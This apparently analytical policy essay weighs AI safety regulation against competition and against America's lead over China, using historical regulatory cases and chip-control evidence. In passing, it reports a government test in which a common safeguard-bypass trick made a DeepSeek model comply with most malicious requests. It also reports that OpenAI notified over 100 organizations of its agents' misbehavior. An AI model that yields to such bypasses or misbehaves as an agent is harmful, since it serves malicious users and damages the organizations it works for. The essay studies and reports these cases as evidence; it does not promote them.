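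Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety duties for the largest developers. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hesitant support, and the governor vetoed it. KQED reported that Amodei later said the bill's precise tests would have gone out of date quickly. He may be right, but a company that wanted to avoid the tests could have made the same argument.

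### Why motives don't settle the question

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Sacks invests in startups, and Fortune (2026) reports that Cohere will be worth around $20 billion after its merger with the German company Aleph Alpha. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they gained customers. The bans had the same effect on drinking whichever group had lobbied harder.

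Motives are also hard to infer from the rules companies support. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules, and OpenAI's did not. The stricter version would have imposed costs on Anthropic as well as its rivals, so a company could have endorsed it either out of sincere concern for safety or to burden its competitors.

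A company's motives can help legislators predict which details of a rule it will try to change. To find out whether a rule protects the leading companies, legislators need evidence of how similar rules have affected competition.

### Website suppliers after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts the use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most websites pass data about visitors to outside suppliers that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018.

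| Change since before the law | All suppliers | Advertising suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of suppliers after one week | −15% | −24% |
| Use of suppliers at the end of 2018 | Back to the earlier level | −6% |
| Market concentration after one week | +17% | +25% |
| Market concentration at the end of 2018 | Back to the earlier level | +6% |

Concentration rose because websites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers, particularly those that Google and Facebook owned. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have expected large suppliers to offer better products or comply with the law more reliably.

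An exemption for small AI developers would not stop shared rules from protecting the leading companies. A hospital may choose Google's model over a startup's exempt one because Google's has passed an audit. The startup might then want to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require.

The recovery by the end of the year is less reassuring than it looks. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law. Websites had also been adding suppliers for years before 2018, and the researchers had no good comparison group for estimating how many websites would have added without the law. The researchers' estimates for the first week are more reliable and show that a rule can quickly shift business to large companies. A strictly enforced rule might have had a larger or longer-lasting effect.

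### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. That year, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. It removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

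Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He modeled the earlier figures using prescription sales and spending on doctors, and estimated that without the 1962 drug law there would have been about 41 new compounds a year after 1962. He therefore attributed the whole decline to the law. He then compared the value of the useful drugs that patients had lost with the money they had saved on useless ones, and concluded that, on balance, the law harmed patients as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs would have.

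That estimate leaves out any improvement in safety, which Peltzman discussed elsewhere. It also depends heavily on the prediction. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law, a decline he attributes to market conditions. British drug research also became less productive in the 1960s, although less sharply than American research, so the law probably caused only part of the American decline.

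The law also had larger benefits than its critics sometimes admit. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had allowed onto the market before 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites evidence that higher standards encourage companies to develop more innovative drugs.

Approval rules can also protect existing manufacturers from competition. *Peltzman Revisited* found that after the FDA made it easier to sell generics, which are copies of existing drugs, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Customers gained more from this than they lost through weaker incentives to invent new drugs.

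Governments can speed up an approval system without abolishing it. In *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, more than half of the drugs had a special designation or went through a faster procedure. *Peltzman Revisited* calculates that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had greater net benefits than any earlier change of this kind.

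The delays now proposed for AI are much shorter than those for drugs, which spend years in clinical trials. But a drug can earn money for a decade or more, while a new AI model may lead the market for only a few months. A 90-day delay could use up much of the time in which a developer hopes to recover its costs. Small drug companies often sell their discoveries to large ones that can afford the final trials, and AI startups might have to do the same if approval became expensive.

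### Airlines before and after 1978

Stigler used airlines as one of his examples. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the market and granted none of them. In 1971 it let American, TWA and United agree to operate fewer flights on some coast-to-coast routes.

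The board did not control airlines that flew within a single state. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on one of these airlines cost $18.75, while the slightly longer flight from Boston to Washington, whose fare the board controlled, cost $41.67.

Congress abolished the controls on airline routes and fares in 1978 but kept the safety rules. Dozens of new airlines started, although they had to meet the same safety standards as United, so the safety rules had not been what kept them out before. Accident rates continued to fall.

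An AI licensing system would resemble the safety rules if every developer that passed the tests received a license, but it would resemble the old board if officials could refuse a license because they thought there were already enough developers. The board also allowed established companies to limit output together, and critics fear that an antitrust exemption would let AI companies do the same.

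### Would a speed limit freeze the order of the race?

How a speed limit affects competition depends on how the law sets the limit. Suppose a leading developer has 1 million chips, a follower has 200,000 and a startup has 20,000. The table shows how many chips each could use to make its models more capable.

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each company's chips | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
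| The same number for every company | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

A percentage preserves the leader's five-to-one advantage over the follower, but the follower can still narrow the gap by buying more chips. It could not if the law fixed each company's allowance at 10% of the chips it owned at the end of 2026. The follower's allowance would stay at 20,000 even if it tripled its chips, and a company founded in 2027 would have no allowance. Governments have created this kind of advantage before by giving fishing quotas to existing boat owners according to their past catches.

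An equal allowance for each company would do the most for competition, but the leading company would oppose it, and companies might split up to claim several allowances. It could also bring more companies to the frontier, which in Gan's model makes a catastrophe more likely. Legislators may therefore have to choose between more competition and greater safety.

Amodei's proposed waiting period could narrow the leader's advantage or preserve it, depending on what triggers the wait. If the rule covers only models better than every existing model, the leader waits while its followers catch up. If it covers any model much better than its developer's last one, all the companies wait and their order stays the same. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so it mainly restrains the company when it is ahead. This is evidence against the charge that all of Amodei's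 proposals benefit his company, although two weeks is a small sacrifice.

### Protecting smaller developers

Legislators can exempt small developers from most of a law. Anthropic proposed an early version of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, according to *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). The exemption addresses much of Sacks's complaint about startups, because it spares them most of the law's paperwork.

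But revenue is a poor guide to danger. In April 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. A company like that could train a frontier model and still be exempt from California's main duties. The law also counts revenue from the previous calendar year, and AI companies can grow fast. In 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A developer that passed $500 million early in one year might not have to publish a framework until the next.

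A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test small developers' models for those abilities. The government could pay for the tests. If a basic test cost $1 million and 50 small developers needed one each year, taxpayers would pay $50 million a year. Similarly, the FDA charges more than $4 million to review most new drugs but can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

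Open models need different treatment. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them and wants the same tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. Such tests can treat open and closed developers alike, but no developer can monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded. That may be a good reason to prohibit open release of the most dangerous models. As thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2*, a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model.

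Legislators can also have outsiders write the detailed rules, as the EU did when it put independent experts in charge of its Code of Practice. The outsiders may know less about the newest models than the companies' engineers do, and may require tests that the engineers would recognize as useless. Companies can share what they know in public hearings without having a vote on the rules, though they will still choose what to disclose.

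An expiry date would give competitors a regular chance to argue that a rule had become a barrier. The Civil Aeronautics Board lasted for 46 years, and Congress had to pass a law to close it. But an expiry date can end a useful law by accident. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats had broad support, yet it lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 during a government shutdown.

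### Could an unregulated race end in a monopoly?

The AI industry could also become more concentrated without any new rules. Amodei told critics in August that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because companies need so much computing power to train and run the best models. He thinks open models help only partly, since their users need computing power too. Recursive self-improvement could let the leader get too far ahead for rivals to catch up. In that case, a rule that slowed self-improvement would protect competition.

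Concentration among AI developers is still a forecast, since the leading companies have stayed fairly close to one another so far. But the US airline industry shows that removing barriers does not guarantee lasting competition. Most of the airlines that started after deregulation in 1978 failed or merged with others, and four companies now carry about three quarters of domestic traffic.

### What would a delay cost?

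Slower AI development could also delay cures. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Regulators may give too little weight to deaths caused by such delays, because an official who approves a dangerous model can expect a public inquiry, while the families of people an earlier cure would have saved may never know that a rule delayed it.

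About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, so each year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a year's delay would have to reduce its probability by at least 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives on average. In Gan's racing scenario, where the risk is 75%, a single month's delay reduces it by about 2 points, so the delay is easily worthwhile. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.5%, and that a year's delay would remove a tenth of it, should oppose the delay because it would reduce the risk by only 0.05 points.

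But delaying new models by a year would not necessarily delay medicine by a year. Researchers could keep using existing models, and new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials. If cures arrived only three months later, the delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths, and reducing the risk by about 0.02 percentage points would be enough to outweigh them. Even the person who puts the risk at 0.5% should then support the delay.

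## Can democracies slow their own companies without losing their lead abroad?

An American law that slowed AI companies would not slow Chinese ones. Amodei treats this as a limit on how much the United States can slow AI development. In September he wrote that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That can be true only if the slowdown is shorter than the lead. If American models are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and a rule delays American companies by three months, they are still six months ahead.

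Chinese developers make some of their progress by distilling American models, so a delay in the United States would slow them too. If half of their progress depends on distillation, a three-month American delay would set them back a month and a half, and a nine-month lead would shrink to seven and a half months instead of six. *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, similarly argues that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere.

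Slowing down could protect the lead from theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets. A rule that shortened the lead by three months but gave companies time to prevent such a theft would leave them six months ahead instead of level.

### How large is the lead?

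Epoch AI, a research organization, measures the gap between American and Chinese models in time. It combines many tests into one index and calculates how long ago American models had the scores that Chinese models have now. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves, using a method from school exams that treats models as students and tasks as questions. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts report the gap as a percentage, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily does the same in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

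Other estimates rest more on judgment. After the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall much further behind.

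| Date | Who | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance scores | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk | Kimi K3 and American models | Little or none |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Performance scores | About 3% |
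| November 2026 | Ahmed | Forecast under tighter US restrictions | Up to 9 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 model was about two months behind the best American models. On CAISI's own set, which includes tests that developers cannot see in advance, it was eight months behind. On a set of difficult science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. You therefore cannot convert a gap of 6% into months unless you know which tests produced it.

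CAISI gives GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1260 and V4 a score of 800, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. The 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance.

A country can also catch up in one skill but not another. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers found it far weaker at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

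Estimates of a lead can depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* counts an open model as having caught up when its score is not clearly worse than an older model's. If the open model had to equal the older model's score, the gap would be six months. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so this choice also affects comparisons between the United States and China.

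Outside testers mostly compare models that the public can use. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, which probably makes their lead longer than it appears from public scores, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Most of this evidence fits a lead of four to nine months, so a rule that delayed American companies by three months might use up between a third and three quarters of it.

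### The lead in computing power

Parrack argues that the United States can slow its companies without falling behind because its more important lead is in computing power, and it has about nine times as much as China. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The estimate uses the same rate of diminishing returns as Gan's model.

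This gives a rough idea of how strict a speed limit could be before Chinese companies began to catch up. Suppose a Chinese company puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable, as racing companies do in Gan's model, and its American rival starts nine months ahead.

| American company's research share | Its speed relative to the Chinese company | What happens to a nine-month lead |
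|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.87 | Grows |
| 15% | 1.02 | Stays about the same |
| 5% | 0.59 | Runs out after 22 months |
| 0.06% | 0.06 | Runs out after 10 months |

The 15% limit that Larsen and Dean examined would roughly preserve the lead. Under a 5% limit, the dangerous period in Gan's model would last 33 months, and Chinese companies would catch up well before it ended. Under a 0.06% limit, which is best for the companies in the model, the period would last 69 months, and the lead would be gone within the first ten. A long slowdown would therefore require China to slow down too.

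The calculation leaves out copying and the help that a better model gives its maker's research. The result would look worse for the United States if the Chinese government made its companies pool their chips. If five American companies split nine units of computing power equally and China pooled its one unit, a 15% limit would leave each American company at 73% of the Chinese speed.

Parrack adds that computing power would still matter if American and Chinese models became equally good, because the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China and assign several AI defenders to every Chinese attacker. This would help in cybersecurity, where much of the work can be split up, but it would help less if one side had a model that could find flaws the other side's models cannot.

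### What chip controls can and cannot do

American law protects much of this advantage by restricting sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Having fewer chips limits how many experiments a developer can run, how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the government can control.

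Chinese developers found ways around the restrictions. According to Parekh, they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centers just outside China, and trained on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted against the chip rentals, while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defenses against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures delayed a flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Tencent also announced a delay, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects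 to need at least 12 months if it loses all access to chips abroad.

Critics can point out that the gap narrowed for much of the time the controls were in force. Scarcity gave Chinese companies a reason to use chips more efficiently, and CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The controls also created a protected market for Huawei, which Parekh now places at the center of China's AI industry. Anthropic replies that companies discover efficient methods by running experiments, which need chips, and that the gap stayed small because of the loopholes.

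That reply is plausible but hard to test while loopholes remain, because its defenders can attribute any Chinese success to them. The November measures allow a fairer test. If Chinese developers have lost most of their foreign chips and the gap has not widened by the autumn of 2027, the controls are a poor way to gain time. The delays so far suggest that the controls work, but these delays are only weeks old, and some are the companies' own forecasts. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it gains from the controls whether or not they make anyone safer.

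Governments can stop chips at a border more easily than they can stop ideas. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs. If a government relied on chip controls alone to protect its companies' lead during a year's slowdown, foreign rivals could make up much of that year by copying.

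### Does any slowdown help China?

Several leading Republicans oppose a slowdown because of China. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but stressed staying ahead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) criticizes Amodei on the grounds that a slowdown would help China.

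The opponents are right that the lead is small, and Chinese developers also appear less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. When CAISI used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Slowing American companies would lose much of its value if it let these Chinese companies take the lead.

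But Johnson was objecting to a moratorium, while Amodei proposes to keep developing at a slower pace. Racing can also cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has had to notify more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. One company's bad year is weak evidence that pacing would have no downside overall, but it does show that racing may not be the fastest approach.

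*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a Lawfare article by two law professors, argues that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line. It also argues that leaders help their followers by showing what works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining its methods. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that the United States has kept leads in stealth aircraft for decades, but say that those leads depend on manufacturing skill, which is harder to copy than software.

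AI depends on chips as well as software, so it falls somewhere between the two. The o1 example is strong evidence that a new method spreads quickly, but it does not show that a short lead is worthless. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A hostile government that had such a model first could have exploited those bugs. Arbel and Tokson also expect recursive self-improvement to bring diminishing returns. But they wrote in May, and METR's November report on Anthropic's faster progress makes a lasting lead somewhat more likely than they suggest.

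In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that when governments give up safety rules to gain speed, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the policy fails even on national security grounds. As evidence that leads are brief, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If each country drops its rules to get ahead of the other, neither gains much time and both become less safe.

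The gap has not closed steadily since then. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, put it at 10% to 15% on average over the year before June 2026. On Epoch AI's index, every leading model from 2023 to 2025 was American. Each lead was brief, but American companies kept renewing it. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, though he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules. The American drug law of 1962 is evidence against this argument.

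His argument works well against repealing rules that cause only short delays, because a few days' advantage will soon disappear anyway. It is weaker as a case for a long slowdown. If the lead is only four months, a rule that delays development by a year could put China eight months ahead just as the models become most dangerous.

How much that would matter depends partly on what China wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. Without answers, officials can cite the need for a lead to justify almost any pace of development.

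### Rules that cost days and rules that cost months

The argument from China applies much more to some of the rules now under discussion than to others. The table below assumes that Chinese companies don't slow down at all, and its figures for waiting periods are Lifland's estimates.

| Rule | Time it costs American developers | What remains of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | Days at most | Almost all |
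| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | 2 to 4 weeks | At least 8 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | 4 to 7 months |
| One-year halt | 12 months | None, and China leads by 3 months |

A company can report an incident to California while it continues training its next model. A 30-day review before release costs the company more but hardly changes the lead in capability, because research continues in the meantime. Politicians and lobbyists have nevertheless used China as an argument against even the least burdensome rules. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China".

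Some rules on care would protect the lead. A requirement to guard model weights against foreign spies may take engineers away from research for a few months, but a single theft could shrink the lead by more than that. Other rules on care can also limit speed. If a developer may not continue training until it has proved that its model is safe, and nobody knows how to prove that, the delay has no fixed limit. Legislators who worry about China should therefore ask how long any rule could delay a developer, including a rule on care.

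### When democracies compete with one another

A democracy can also lose AI companies to another democracy with looser rules, which is a form of regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, argue that governments competing for leadership in AI must weigh this danger against fragmentation, in which companies face different rules in different markets. They expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but think national interests will pull the clubs apart. Companies will also try to shape the rules in their own favor, which is easier if they can play one government off against another.

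In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice. Threatening to leave a large market is easier than leaving it. Still, governments respond to such pressure. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Member states had failed to agree on the proposal, so American pressure was probably not the only reason.

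A government with a large market can bind companies based elsewhere only as long as complying costs them less than leaving. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year, $2 billion of it in the EU. It will accept European safety tests that cost $200 million. But if the EU limited the pace of all its research, and rivals took a third of its worldwide profit as a result, complying would cost $3.3 billion. The company would do better to leave and lose $2 billion. Each developer would also fear that a rival might leave first and get ahead.

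Market access is therefore better suited to spreading rules about how carefully companies develop AI than rules about how fast. A club of democracies could enforce a speed limit only if it included the United States, where all five leading developers are based, and the American government has not signed the Paris Call. The United States could also stop its companies from escaping a limit by training abroad. Its November rule already restricts who may use American chips in foreign data centers, and Congress could attach safety conditions to the same chips. A developer that moved its training to the Persian Gulf would then still be bound by the American speed limit.
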